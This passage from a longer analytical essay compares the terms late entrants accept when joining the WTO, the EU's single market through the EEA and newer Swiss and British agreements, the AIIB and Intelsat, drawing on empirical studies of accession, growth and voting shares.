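The trend in the length of talks could appear without any learning. If ten applicants start at about the same time, the last to finish will have taken longest, even if members treated all ten alike. Applicants with the most to reform may also tend to finish last, which would lengthen their lists of commitments. But later cases do fit Jones's account. Tang and Wei (2008), in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, found a median of 27 commitments among 15 states that joined in the WTO's first seven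 years. Afghanistan made 37 and Ethiopia's draft report lists 32, despite the softer guidelines for the least developed countries.

Applicants' working parties have ranged from a handful of members to about 50 for Russia. Neumayer (2013), in *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations*, argued that members take a seat so that they can delay the applicant or extract concessions from it. He analysed who had sat on working parties since 1968, to see how far three trade interests explained their choice:

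- Trade with the applicant makes up a large share of the member's income, and the two have no trade agreement already.
- The member and the applicant sell similar products in the same markets.
- The two have few trade agreements in common with large third countries. Where they share many, the accession changes less for the member.

The main weakness of this approach is that we cannot infer a member's intentions from its attendance. A member may attend to learn about a new market or to help the applicant join.

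### Easier terms for political friends

The United States helped Japan join the GATT in the 1950s, even offering tariff cuts to members that gave Japan tariff concessions. Japan joined in 1955 without conceding much on trade. Davis and Wilf (2017), in *Joining the Club*, tested whether political ties like this one explain which countries joined the GATT and the WTO, and how quickly.

Davis and Wilf used a *duration model*, which estimates the chance that something happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Their data run from 1948 to 2014. One part follows 144 countries from when they were first able to apply, and 137 of them did. The other follows 80 countries that had to negotiate, from application to entry, and 62 of them had finished. Davis and Wilf measured political closeness by a country's level of democracy, how often it voted with the United States at the United Nations,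 and how many of its allies were already members.

Countries that voted more like the members applied sooner. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of voting similarity, roughly the distance between communist Bulgaria in the early 1980s and Bolivia during the Cold War, raised the probability of applying in the first possible year by 23 percentage points.

The effects on negotiations were smaller but in the same direction. Each extra point on a democracy scale from −10 to 10 went with a 3.7% higher chance of finishing the talks in any given year, which compounds to about 44% over ten points, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Each point of voting similarity, on a scale from −100 to 100, went with a 1.1% higher chance. The number of allies, the openness of the applicant's economy and its trade with existing members had no clear effect on the length of talks.

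Davis and Wilf also compared voting records with the terms that applicants accepted, using data collected for Allee and Scalera's *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations* (2012). Applicants that voted more like the United States had cut their tariffs less, faced smaller working parties and accepted fewer commitment paragraphs.

Individual cases fit this pattern. South Korea joined the GATT in 1967 after its working party met three times, and the United States dropped its demands on cars. Poland, which Washington hoped to draw away from Moscow, applied in 1959 and joined in 1967 with its planned economy intact. Bulgaria, a closer Soviet ally, did not apply until 1986, and its working party first met in 1990. Iran applied to the WTO in 1996, but the United States blocked a working party until 2005, when Washington and the Europeans allowed one as an incentive in nuclear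 talks.

Davis and Wilf acknowledge that observational data cannot prove that political closeness caused the easier entry. A country that votes with the United States may have other qualities that speed up its talks, such as officials trained in American trade law. Some of the easy entries date from the Cold War, when the GATT asked little of most applicants, but the link between alignment and early application also holds after the Cold War.

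These results are consistent with Pelc's. Exporters want a valuable market opened, and foreign ministries want a useful ally admitted. Both motives are part of *g* in the formula, but only being a useful ally seems to have got applicants better terms. China in the 1990s had a very large market and few political allies among the leading members, so both explanations predict the hard terms it got.

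### Trade and growth after hard terms

In 2004 the economist Andrew Rose reported that GATT and WTO members traded no more than non-members. If he was right, latecomers gained no extra trade from their concessions. Allee and Scalera proposed that this result was an average across members whose gains differed widely, because some had joined within days without changing any policy and others had spent more than a decade reforming.

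They studied all countries from 1950 to 2006 and sorted the members into three groups: early members, former colonies that entered automatically, and states that went through rigorous accession. The codebook for their data, *Description of Variables in the Dataset* (2012), lists their measures of rigour: the length of the talks, the size of the working party, the number of questions it asked, the fall in average tariffs and the number of commitment paragraphs. Trade grew most for the states that liberalised most to join, especially in the first years after entry, and did not grow for states that did little to join.

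Allee and Scalera measured success by a country's total trade, which includes its imports. A country that cuts its own tariffs will usually import more, whether or not other countries treat it better. The result therefore shows that the reforms took effect, but it is weaker evidence that the entrant received something valuable from the other members.

Tang and Wei looked at income instead. They compared the change in growth in developing countries that joined between 1990 and 2001 with the change in other developing countries over the same years, and counted the difference as the effect of accession. By the year before they joined, entrants' growth had risen about 2.4 percentage points more than the others', and it stayed high for the next four years.

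Tang and Wei compared the first years of membership with the eight years before entry. As in Allee and Scalera's study, the gains went to countries that had to negotiate. Until the end of 1994, Article XXVI 5(c) of the GATT let a former colony of a member join if that member sponsored it, and other members could not block its entry or demand reforms. Eighteen countries joined this way between 1990 and 1994.

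| | Entry by negotiation | Automatic entry |
|---|---|---|
| Grew faster after joining than before | 18 of 25 | 8 of 17 |
| Invested a larger share of output after joining | 13 of 22 | 6 of 16 |
| Rise in the investment share by the third year, relative to other countries | about 18% | about 3% |

Tang and Wei estimated that negotiated accession left an economy permanently about 20% larger. Among the states that joined after 1995, those that made more commitments also grew faster, and the effect was stronger where courts and regulators were weak. They concluded that a promise to the WTO can partly substitute for good government at home. Investors believe the promise because breaking it has consequences. Unlike Allee and Scalera, they did not find that the length of the talks made a difference.

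A 20% gain over five years means nearly four extra percentage points of growth a year, which is a lot for trade commitments to produce on their own. *WTO accession and growth* (Brotto, Jakubik and Piermartini, 2021), a later WTO staff paper, extended the analysis to 32 entrants and estimated an even larger gain of 30% five years after joining.

The strongest doubt concerns the former communist countries, which made up 14 of Tang and Wei's 25 negotiated entrants. Their economies had collapsed around 1990, so the eight years before entry often included a deep recession, and almost any recovery would look like an improvement. Tang and Wei answered that these countries joined on average 8.7 years after their change of regime, and on widely varying dates. They also found that growth rose significantly in the first two years after entry among countries that had never been communist. They admitted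 that many of the former communist countries were also signing agreements with the EU in the mid-1990s, which makes the effects of those agreements hard to separate from the effects of entry. Their answer deals less well with this problem than with the recovery.

### Concessions that pay the entrant

Even with these doubts, the results make it hard to treat every concession as a loss, as the bargaining formula does. Suppose a latecomer concedes 10, of which 4 is for reforms that also benefit its own economy by 4. Its net loss is then 6. Economists have long made this point about tariffs. Evenett and Primo Braga (2005), in a World Bank trade note, pointed out that a country that opens its own market gets cheaper and more varied imports.

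A government might still need outside pressure to make a reform that benefits the country, because the firms that lose from it are better organised than the customers who gain. Tang and Wei suggested that a government can use the promise of better access to foreign markets to win over groups that would otherwise resist. This is the simplest explanation of why reformers in Mexico, China and Ethiopia wanted some of the obligations that foreign negotiators asked for.

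But the evidence is about whole packages of commitments, and Tang and Wei could not say which reforms helped. They gave each commitment the same weight, so a promise to end price controls counts as much as a promise to report on privatisation plans. They also left China out of their main estimate of the effect of commitments because its 147 (by their count) were so far from the median. Their results therefore do not show whether the terms that hurt Chinese exporters, such as the special safeguard, did China any good, and there is little reason to think they did.

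The studies also do not show that entrants got as good a deal as founders. Tang and Wei compared entrants with developing countries whose status did not change in those years. Entrants may have done well by that standard and still given up more for the same membership than a state that joined in 1948.

### The applicants missing from the data

All these studies face a *selection problem*, which arises when the cases in the data differ from those left out. Suppose that four states would gain 20, 14, 6 and 3 from membership before the cost of entry, and that the terms of entry don't affect these gains. Four other states have the same expected gains. The members offer the first four easy terms, which cost each state 2, and the other four hard terms, which cost each state 10.

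| Gain from membership before the cost of entry | Offered easy terms (cost 2) | Offered hard terms (cost 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | joins | joins |
| 14 | joins | joins |
| 6 | joins | gives up |
| 3 | joins | gives up |
| **Average gain of those that joined** | **10.75** | **17** |

Hard terms raised the average gain among members only by driving away the two states with the least to gain. A researcher who looked only at members would find that those that accepted hard terms gained 6.25 more, and might wrongly conclude that hard terms are good for entrants. After the cost of entry, the states that joined on hard terms are better off by 7 on average and those that joined on easy terms by 8.75.

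Selection can also distort studies of which applicants get harsher terms. Pelc's 18 countries had all accepted their terms. If members had made harsh demands of some poor countries and those countries had walked away, the poor countries left in the data would make members look more lenient toward poor countries than they were. According to Davis and Wilf, Mexico broke off nearly finished GATT talks in 1979, partly to show its independence from the United States, and joined seven years later. Data on final terms leave out the deal it turned down.

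Davis and Wilf's duration model includes the 18 applicant countries still negotiating and counts them as evidence of slow talks. But it records only how long each country has waited, not which terms the country refused.

As one of several checks, Tang and Wei looked separately at the year of application, reasoning that the effects of reforms a government was planning anyway would appear then. Growth did rise in the two to four years after countries applied, then faded, and rose again as entry approached. They argued that an applicant can choose when to apply but has little control over when it gets in. For instance, Mexico was the last member to sign a deal with China, so it had a large say in the date of China's entry.

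Another check used a two-step method developed by the economist James Heckman. The first step predicts which countries are members from features such as income, trade and voting at the United Nations, then uses the prediction errors to build a measure of the unobserved causes of membership. The second step adds this measure to the growth equation. If those unobserved causes had also made countries grow, the measure should have helped explain growth, but it did not.

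This correction helps less than it seems to. The method works best with a variable that affects whether a country joins but not how fast it grows, and income and trade plainly affect both. Without such a variable, the correction depends on a statistical assumption about the errors. That assumption failed a test in the full sample and passed in a smaller one, though both samples gave similar results. The method also models which countries joined, not which terms they accepted, and the example above depends on the terms.

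The automatic route offers better protection against selection bias. Countries were eligible because of their colonial history, whatever they expected to gain, and all of them used it except Algeria and Cambodia. The two groups also grew at similar rates before entry, but they differed in other ways, since the automatic group included no former communist countries. Harder terms probably helped some entrants, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

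### Unequal terms as a way to share gains

Hard terms can also make possible an entry that would otherwise fail. *Discriminatory European Union Membership and the Redistribution of Enlargement Gains* (Plümper and Schneider, 2007) explains the EU's unequal terms as a way to divide the gains from enlargement.

In an example with invented numbers, a new member would gain 10 from entry. One existing member would gain 2, and another, whose workers fear competition, would lose 3 and therefore veto it. If the entrant waits several years for free movement of workers, it gives up 4 and the worried member gains 4. The entrant then gains 6 and the two existing members gain 2 and 1, so nobody has a reason to block the treaty. The entrant accepts second-class terms because the alternative is no entry.

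The transition periods of 2004 partly fit this explanation. Germany and Austria, which kept their restrictions on workers longest, bordered the new members and feared an influx. The low farm payments fit less well, because they saved money for all the countries that paid into the budget, including those with no particular reason to fear enlargement. The explanation is also hard to test statistically, because there have been so few enlargements and a treaty doesn't show whether a member needed an unequal term as compensation or demanded it because it could.

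### Influence after entry

Most of these studies measure what entrants conceded, how long they waited, or how their economies performed afterwards. None of these outcomes shows how much say an entrant had over later rules. A country could, for example, grow quickly under rules it had no part in writing.

Kennard (2017), in *The Politics of Expertise*, comes closest to measuring influence. She studied how members use working parties to shape the terms of future entrants. In her model, two committees decide in turn whether to adopt the same policy, and each must be unanimous to adopt it. Some committee members want whatever policy works best, while others always vote against adoption. The second committee can see what the first decided but not why.

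Suppose that the second committee starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that the policy is a good idea. It then gets information in favour of the policy that is right 70% of the time, which raises its confidence to 61%, enough to adopt it. But the first committee rejected the policy. If the second thinks there was only a 20% chance that the first included someone who would always vote no, the rejection lowers its confidence to 47%, and it rejects the policy too. If it puts that chance at 50%, it gives the rejection less weight, so its confidence falls only to 54% and it adopts the policy. A stubborn member of an early committee can therefore decide a question for a later committee that it doesn't belong to.

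Members should therefore be keenest to take part early, when their decisions can set a precedent. Kennard tested this by analysing the text of negotiating documents and recording which members took part in every WTO accession up to that time. Members took part more often when the talks covered subjects they had already shown an interest in, and when the talks raised subjects new to the accession process.

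This is evidence that members try to influence future terms, but not that they succeed, and Kennard's tests do not separate founders from latecomers. The pattern still matters for a state that joins late. It can sit on every later working party, as Taiwan does on Uzbekistan's, but earlier members have already settled many of the questions that set precedents, including those in its own accession.

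## States that stayed outside and states that hurried in

Norway applies much of the EU's law but has no vote on any of it, whereas states that join late can at least take part in later decisions. Norwegian voters rejected membership in 1972, soon after the founders had opened members' fishing grounds to one another, and again in November 1994, when 52.2% voted no. By the second vote Norway already belonged to the European Economic Area (EEA), which took effect in January 1994 and extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The EEA does not cover the EU's farm and fisheries policies or its common external tariff.

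When the EU passes a single-market law, a joint committee of the EU and the three states adds it to the EEA Agreement. Norway's parliament must consent if the law requires new legislation or spending. A surveillance authority and a court, both separate from the EU's, check that the three states comply. Norway can refuse a law, but the EU may then suspend the related part of the agreement.

### What two Norwegian reviews found

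The Norwegian government has twice asked independent committees to examine this arrangement. The first committee's report, *Outside and Inside* (EEA Review Committee, 2012), found that Norway had adopted about three-quarters of the EU's legislative acts, and that EU law had affected about 170 of Norway's 600 statutes and about 1,000 regulations. The share of acts is a poor measure of how much of Norwegian politics the EU decides, because it gives a technical standard for tractors the same weight as a law on working hours.

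By the end of 2011 Norway had accepted more than 6,000 new EU acts and had never used its right to refuse one. Politicians had proposed using it for only 17 of them. Parliament voted on 287 EU matters in these two decades and approved 265 of them unanimously. Around the time the committee reported, the government was planning a first refusal, of a directive that opened letter delivery to competition, but a new government dropped the plan in 2013.

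A right may go unused because it is worthless or because its holders like most of what they get. The committee leaned towards the second explanation, since it found few serious conflicts between EU rules and Norwegian policy. But it also called the lack of a vote the most problematic part of the arrangement and described it as what Norway gives up for integration without membership. Almost no Norwegian party had the EEA as its first choice, but most had it as their second, and supporters and opponents of membership could both accept it.

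The second committee reached much the same conclusion twelve years later. The Norwegian government's *The Committee's main findings, assessments and recommendations* endorses the earlier description of a "surplus in benefits, but a deficit in co-determination" and calls the lack of influence a growing democratic problem. Norway takes part in 32 of the EU's 48 agencies, which help to prepare and apply EU rules. The committee thought this gave Norway new ways to exert influence, though it remains excluded from the EU's decision-making bodies.

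Norway had one informal way to resist, which was to delay adding EU laws to the agreement. It built up a large backlog, especially on energy. The committee noted that the EU now tolerated this less and was linking the backlog to other matters that Norway cared about.

The committee also warned that Norway could lose some of the market access it had paid for. The EU increasingly protects its economy with trade measures, and Norway is outside its trade policy. During the pandemic the EU restricted exports to Norway, which Norway considered contrary to the EEA agreement, although the EEA helped get the restrictions lifted quickly. In November 2025, after the committee had finished its work, the EU limited imports of certain ferroalloys used in steelmaking and refused to exempt Norway and Iceland.

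For 2021–28, the three EEA states outside the EU agreed to pay about €3.3 billion in grants to the EU's poorer members. Norway pays nearly all of it, roughly €80 a year per Norwegian. *EEA at 30*, from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), estimates that Norway's real income is about 2–6% higher than it would be without the EEA. The estimate does not measure what Norwegians lose by lacking a vote, because full membership would give them the same market.

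### Switzerland's new agreements

Swiss voters rejected the EEA in 1992, and their government then negotiated market access subject by subject. The EU came to dislike this arrangement because Swiss rules did not keep up with changes in EU rules. In May 2021 Switzerland broke off talks on a general framework. The EU stopped updating the agreement that spared Swiss makers of medical devices a second round of product checks, and it excluded Switzerland from full participation in its research programme, Horizon Europe.

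The harm came from the EU's decision to let existing benefits lapse, so this was not go-it-alone power in Gruber's sense. The effect on a Swiss manufacturer was similar, though, because the old status quo was no longer available.

Switzerland and the EU signed most of a new package on 2 March 2026. It covers 94 EU legal acts, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*. Slides from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), *Package «Stabilisation and further development of Switzerland-EU relations»*, list six areas in which Switzerland would follow changes in EU law: product approvals, free movement of people, land transport, air transport, electricity and food safety. Farm policy stays out, as it does for Norway.

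Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis insists that Switzerland would examine each new act before deciding whether to adopt it, according to Le News' *Swiss government submits EU agreements package to parliament* (2026). If it refuses, the EU may respond with measures in proportion to the refusal, and an arbitration tribunal can judge whether they are proportionate. When a dispute depends on the meaning of EU law, the tribunal must ask the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer is binding, as *Questions and answers on the broad package of measures* explains.

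Switzerland accepts rules it cannot vote on and in exchange gets *decision shaping*, meaning the EU consults it while drafting laws in the areas it joins. Norway has long had something similar. The Swiss parliament evidently doubts that consultation is enough, because the lower house's foreign affairs committee voted unanimously for stronger rights for parliament and the cantons when Switzerland adopts EU law.

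The same committee approved about 3.5 billion francs in credits for poorer EU members and for migration, and 193 million francs for the student exchange programme Erasmus+, according to cash.ch's *Federführende Nationalratskommission gegen Ständemehr beim EU-Paket*. The Erasmus+ money covers only 2027, and the upper house had approved it by 23 votes to 19.

The European Parliament consented to the package on 25 November by 584 votes to 13, with 60 abstentions, according to Libnanews' *EU–Switzerland* (2026). Switzerland is much more divided. The upper house voted 29 to 15 merely to take up the package, and it wants any referendum to require majorities of both voters and cantons. The lower house planned its main debate for December, and the popular vote will probably not come before 2028. The Swiss People's Party, the country's largest, calls the package a "treaty of submission".

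About half of Swiss goods exports go to the EU, while Switzerland is the EU's fourth-largest trading partner, according to OTS's *Lopatka* (2026). That imbalance probably explains why Switzerland adopts EU law and not the reverse. Switzerland has still kept more control than Norway because it adopts fewer EU rules, but this took more than thirty years of piecemeal talks.

### Britain's return to some EU rules

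Britain had a vote on these rules for 47 years and helped to write many of them. It left the EU in January 2020 and the single market at the end of that year. Northern Ireland kept applying EU rules on goods so that the Irish land border could stay open. Thirty members of its assembly can ask the British government to stop a changed EU rule from applying there. In December 2024 unionist members asked it to stop a change to the rules on labelling chemicals, and the government refused a month later.

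In May 2025 Britain and the EU set out terms for bringing the rest of the country, outside Northern Ireland, back under some EU rules. Britain would follow EU law on food, plants and animals as it changed, and the two would link their carbon markets on similar terms. The EU would consult Britain early in the drafting of new rules. Independent arbitrators would settle disputes, with the Court of Justice as the final authority on EU law, and Britain would help pay for the EU systems it used. These terms are close to Switzerland's. On the same day Britain agreed to let EU boats fish in its waters until June 2038, twelve years longer than it had already promised.

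The EU has charged separately for its programmes. In December 2025 Britain agreed to pay about £570 million to take part in Erasmus+ in 2027–28. A month earlier, talks on its joining SAFE, the EU's €150 billion fund of defence loans, had failed because Britain thought the price too high. Within weeks, Canada joined the same fund for a very small fee. British arms firms are larger than Canada's and stood to win far more of the contracts. The difference in price fits Pelc's finding that entrants with more valuable markets face heavier demands, except that here the EU was charging for access to its own market.

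| | Norway | Switzerland | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | In force since 1994 | Signed in March 2026, not yet ratified | Terms outlined in May 2025 |
| EU rules it follows | Most of the single market | Six areas | Food, plants, animals and carbon trading (goods rules already apply in Northern Ireland) |
| Main payment | Most of €3.3 billion in grants for 2021–28 | About 3.5 billion francs in credits for cohesion and migration | A share of the cost of the EU systems it uses |
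| Say over new rules | Consultation, and a place in 32 EU agencies | Consultation | Consultation |

All three are rich enough to pay for access without membership and to turn down terms they dislike. Turkey has had a harder time. It has been in a customs union with the EU since the end of 1995, so it charges the EU's external tariff on industrial goods without voting on it. When the EU signs a trade agreement with a country such as South Korea, Korean goods can reach Turkey duty-free through the EU, but Turkish exporters get no matching access to South Korea until Turkey negotiates its own deal. Turkey has complained about this for years but has been unable to change it. A poor state outside a dominant club would probably do at least as badly, though one example is weak evidence.

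### What it costs to be outside

A country that leaves shows the cost of being outside better than one that never joined, because researchers can compare it before and after. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, assumes that the new trading relationship will lower productivity by 4% in the long run compared with staying in the EU. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Brexit had already reduced Britain's national income per person by 6–8%. Both figures are uncertain because the pandemic and the war in Ukraine happened in the same years. The British government expected the deals on food and carbon trading to add nearly £9 billion to the economy by 2040. That is about 0.3% of today's national income, so following the EU's rules in a few sectors would recover only a small part of the loss.

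The result for the WTO is very different. *On the Effects of GATT/WTO Membership on Trade* (Larch, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) studies trade in manufactured goods among 178 trading partners from 1980 to 2016. It uses a gravity model, which explains trade between two countries mainly by their economic size and the distance between them. Most earlier studies counted only trade between countries. This one also counts what firms sell at home, because a country that lowers its barriers may start to export goods it used to sell at home and import goods it used to make.

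They found membership had raised trade between members by 171% and trade between members and non-members by about 88%. Suppose two countries would trade goods worth 100 if neither belonged to the GATT or the WTO. They would trade 188 if one belonged and 271 if both did. An outsider that joins therefore raises its trade with a member by 44%, from 188 to 271. It had already received more than half of the total gain before joining.

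Outsiders gain because much of what a WTO member does applies to everyone. Members publish their trade rules, and most of them charge non-members the same tariffs as members. This makes *d*, the harm each member does to outsiders in the bargaining formula, negative. If *b* is 1, *n* is 20 and *g* is 10, changing *d* from 0.5 to −0.5 reduces the concession *t* from 10 to 0. Outsiders should be able to join such a club on easy terms, which makes the hard terms that many WTO entrants accepted more surprising.

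One explanation is that an outsider can lose more than the average suggests. Larch and colleagues cite an estimate that ending Washington's yearly decisions on China's trade status accounted for 22% of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States after accession. Other applicants may also have made concessions for security that trade figures measure poorly.

The 171% and 88% estimates are at the high end of the research. When Larch and colleagues left out home sales, the same method gave a slightly negative effect. Two of the four researchers also worked at the WTO, which has an interest in the answer. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and found an average gain of 23% in trade between members and 14% in trade between members and non-members. Its preferred estimates for trade between members were 38% and 54%, depending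 on the method. The two averages come from partly different sets of studies, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. In both the larger and smaller estimates, though, outsiders gained a good part of what members did.

These gains depend on the members' decision to open their markets to everyone, and outsiders could also trade among themselves. Switzerland sells about half its goods outside the EU. A club with a monopoly on something outsiders badly needed could withhold it, and they would have no other seller. The cases of Norway and Switzerland therefore give little idea of how badly outsiders can fare.

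### Do states really fall like dominoes?

Outsiders can gain when the WTO grows, because it mostly lowers barriers for everyone. A regional bloc lowers them only for its members, so each entry can put more pressure on the states left out, as Baldwin's domino model predicts. Researchers have therefore tested the model on regional agreements.

Baldwin and Rieder tested it on the EU's enlargements and found support for it. Peter Egger and Mario Larch (2008), in *Interdependent Preferential Trade Agreement Memberships*, studied pairs of countries around the world over half a century and found that two countries were more likely to sign a trade agreement, or to join an existing one, if others had already done so. The effect was weaker for agreements further away. Baldwin and Danilo Jaimovich (2012), in *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?*, measured more directly how much a country stood to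 lose when one of its trading partners made a deal with a rival.

Baldwin and Jaimovich measure the pressure on a country to sign a trade agreement when one of its trading partners signs with a rival. They multiply the share of the country's exports that goes to the partner by the share of the partner's imports that comes from the rival. If a country sends 40% of its exports to the partner, and the rival supplies a quarter of the partner's imports, the result is 0.10. If the country sent the partner only 5% of its exports, the result would be about 0.01, and its exporters would have much less reason to lobby for an agreement. Baldwin and Jaimovich found that countries under more of this pressure were more likely to sign agreements themselves, after allowing for other economic, political and geographical causes.

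These studies are good evidence that the pressure extends beyond EFTA, but weaker evidence of why states sign. Neighbours often react to the same event, as the countries of central Europe did when the Soviet bloc collapsed, and a statistician may mistake that for one country reacting to another. Many of the agreements in the worldwide data are also new treaties between two countries, which both sides write. A state that joins the EU has to accept a finished text, so we should expect more states to hesitate.

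Norway and Switzerland also suggest that counting members understates the pressure to join. Exporters in both countries wanted access to the single market, and both governments obtained much of it by adopting EU rules without joining. In data that record only EU membership, both countries appear unaffected by that pressure.

### The rush to found the AIIB

In 2015 many states hurried to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), though staying out would have done their trade little harm. President Xi Jinping had proposed the bank in 2013 to lend for roads, power stations and similar projects. The United States had doubts about its standards and discouraged its allies from joining. China set 31 March 2015 as the deadline for applying as a founder.

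On 12 March 2015 Britain said it would apply to join the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and an American official complained to the *Financial Times* about Britain's "constant accommodation" of China. France, Germany and Italy announced their own decisions within a week. South Korea and Australia followed before the deadline, and the bank ended up with 57 founding members. The United States and Japan stayed out.

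Firms from any country, member or not, can compete for contracts that the bank finances, so German exporters had little to fear if Germany stayed out. The main cause of joining in the domino model was therefore missing. Each announcement probably still made the next one easier, because Britain took most of the American criticism and Washington could hardly punish all its allies at once.

Each founder received 600 extra votes, a small fraction of the more than 1.15 million votes the bank had when it began. Most votes came from shares, at one vote per share, and 12% were *basic votes*, which all members split equally.

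| | Shares | Total votes | Share of all votes | Part of its votes due to founder status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 297,804 | about 300,800 | 26.1% | 0.2% |
| Britain | 30,547 | about 33,600 | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Maldives | 72 | about 3,100 | 0.3% | 19% |

The 600-vote bonus mattered to the Maldives because its total vote was tiny, but it gave Britain only about 0.05 percent of the vote, which cannot have justified a quarrel with the United States. Founders also got the right to serve, permanently or in turn, as director or deputy director for their group of countries, which is more useful to a small state than the extra votes.

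The founders probably gained more from two other benefits, negotiating the bank's charter and dividing about 98% of its capital among themselves. Canada applied in 2016 and joined in 2018 with 9,954 shares, while Spain, a founder with a smaller economy, had 17,615. Canada also paid in less money, so it was not overcharged for joining late, but it could only take shares the founders had left and got correspondingly few votes.

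It is hard to say how much the late founders changed the charter. Negotiators held five main meetings between November 2014 and May 2015, and most of the European governments arrived for the last two or three. During the rush to join in March 2015, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that China had offered to give up a veto to win European support. The final charter requires 75% of the votes for the most important decisions, such as electing the president or amending the charter, so China can block them alone with its 26%. If the Europeans joined to prevent a Chinese veto, they failed. They may have got better rules on procurement or the environment than China would otherwise have written, but no one has a draft China wrote without them to compare with the final charter.

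The decisions to join are still informative. Dozens of governments accepted political disadvantages to take part while the rules were still open, when they could have waited a year to see how the bank turned out. They may have wanted China's goodwill as much as influence over the bank, and a deadline let China see who would offer that goodwill. Either way, by waiting they would have lost an opportunity they could not get back later.

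Canada joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank late and held about 1% of the votes, too few to change how the bank was run. In June 2023 the bank's Canadian communications chief resigned, saying that Communist Party members dominated the institution, which the bank denied. Canada froze its dealings with the bank the same day.

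## Whether later members can rewrite founding rules

Canada joined the AIIB too late to help write its charter. Latecomers may do better where the founders have promised to review their terms. Intelsat's founders made such a promise in 1964, and in 1973 its members replaced the founding terms and took away the United States' majority. The states that negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the 1960s also promised a review, but when the treaty's members met in 1995, they extended it indefinitely without changing its text.

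### How Intelsat shared out its votes

In 1962 the US Congress set up a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the US government negotiated with a small group of rich countries because that was quicker. It got terms that suited it in return for a promise to renegotiate them later. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology and settled for the best deal they could get.

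Under the interim agreement of August 1964, each member paid a percentage of the cost of the satellites, called its quota, and held the same percentage of the votes on the governing committee. The quotas reflected forecasts of each country's use, based on its international telephone traffic. The founders also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Comsat both held the American quota and managed the system.

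When a new member joined, the others gave up part of their quotas in proportion. But members not on the original list of 19 could never hold more than 17% between them, however many joined.

Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1% and the lowest it could fall to at 50.5%. These figures are inconsistent, because 83% of 60.1 is 49.9, which is less than a majority. The 60.1 is probably a mistake for 61.0, the American quota given in the treaty's annex, which is printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). With 61.0, the 19 quotas add up to exactly 100, and 83% of the American quota is 50.6, so the United States was guaranteed a majority.

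| | Original quota | Quota once later members hold 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| 15 European signatories | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| All later members together | 0% | 17.0% |

On 14 important matters, including budgets, launches and the financial terms for new members, the United States needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at first the United States needed some European votes too. If the committee could not agree within 60 days on certain decisions about the first satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5%, which those three countries could meet without European votes.

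Later members weakened Europe's position more than America's. Once they filled their 17%, the United States could find 24.1% of the votes outside Europe and would no longer need European support. The later members still could not pass anything that the United States opposed. By early 1969 there were 48 of them, so an equal split of the 17% would have given each about 0.35%. A committee seat required 1.5%. Members could combine their quotas to reach that share, but five average latecomers would have had to share one seat.

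The agreement required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of the committee's report. The new terms had to protect members' investments and give every member a chance to help decide general policy. But the interim terms would stay in force until new ones replaced them, so the United States would keep its majority if the talks failed.

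### What later members asked for

The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969 with 67 member states. *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969) contains the opening statements. Later members disagreed with one another, most sharply over whether groups of countries could launch their own regional satellites.

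Malaysia, which had joined after the founding, wanted a single global system. Its delegate warned that a few rich nations would otherwise band together and take the profitable traffic, leaving poor ones "to shoulder the burden of the global system". New Zealand, an early member but not one of the original 19, agreed that regional systems would make circuits more expensive for most members. Indonesia wanted to keep the regional option open because it had more than 3,000 islands to connect and hoped for closer cooperation in Southeast Asia.

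Turkey asked for help with training. It expected to pay foreign specialists about a million dollars a year to run a single ground station.

Several of Intelsat's founders also asked for a more equal organisation. Canada and Switzerland called for an assembly of all member states, and the interim committee, on which the United States held a majority of the votes, had already unanimously recommended one. Switzerland argued that the terms had to change because about half the members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, had been unable to join Intelsat.

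The Soviet Union attended as an observer and presented the principles of Intersputnik, a rival system that it and its allies had proposed in 1968. Any country could take part, all countries in the governing body would have equal rights, and each would pay and earn in proportion to its use. The Soviet bloc launched Intersputnik in 1971, but it stayed tiny. Most states evidently preferred a system that reached nearly everywhere, even though it gave them only a small vote.

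The talks took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969, said in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985) that the central question was whether, and how far, to make an American-run organisation international. Japan and Australia, both founders, proposed a compromise during the second conference, in early 1970. A working group turned it into a draft, and the members agreed the final text in May 1971.

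### What changed in 1973

The new agreement came into force on 12 February 1973 (*Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1981).

| | Interim terms | Definitive terms |
|---|---|---|
| American vote | 61.0% at first, never below 50.6% | Depends on use, at most 40% |
| Support the United States needs for an important decision | Others with 12.5%, or sometimes 8.5% | At least three other governors, with about 27% if it votes its full 40% |
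| Can the United States block a decision alone? | Yes | No |
| Assembly with one vote per state | None | Yes |
| Seats for small members | Groups with a combined 1.5% | Also up to five seats for regional groups of at least five members, whatever their shares |
| Management | Comsat | Comsat on contract until 1979, under a director general from the end of 1976 at the latest |
| Separate international systems | Against the agreed aim of a single system | Allowed after consultation |

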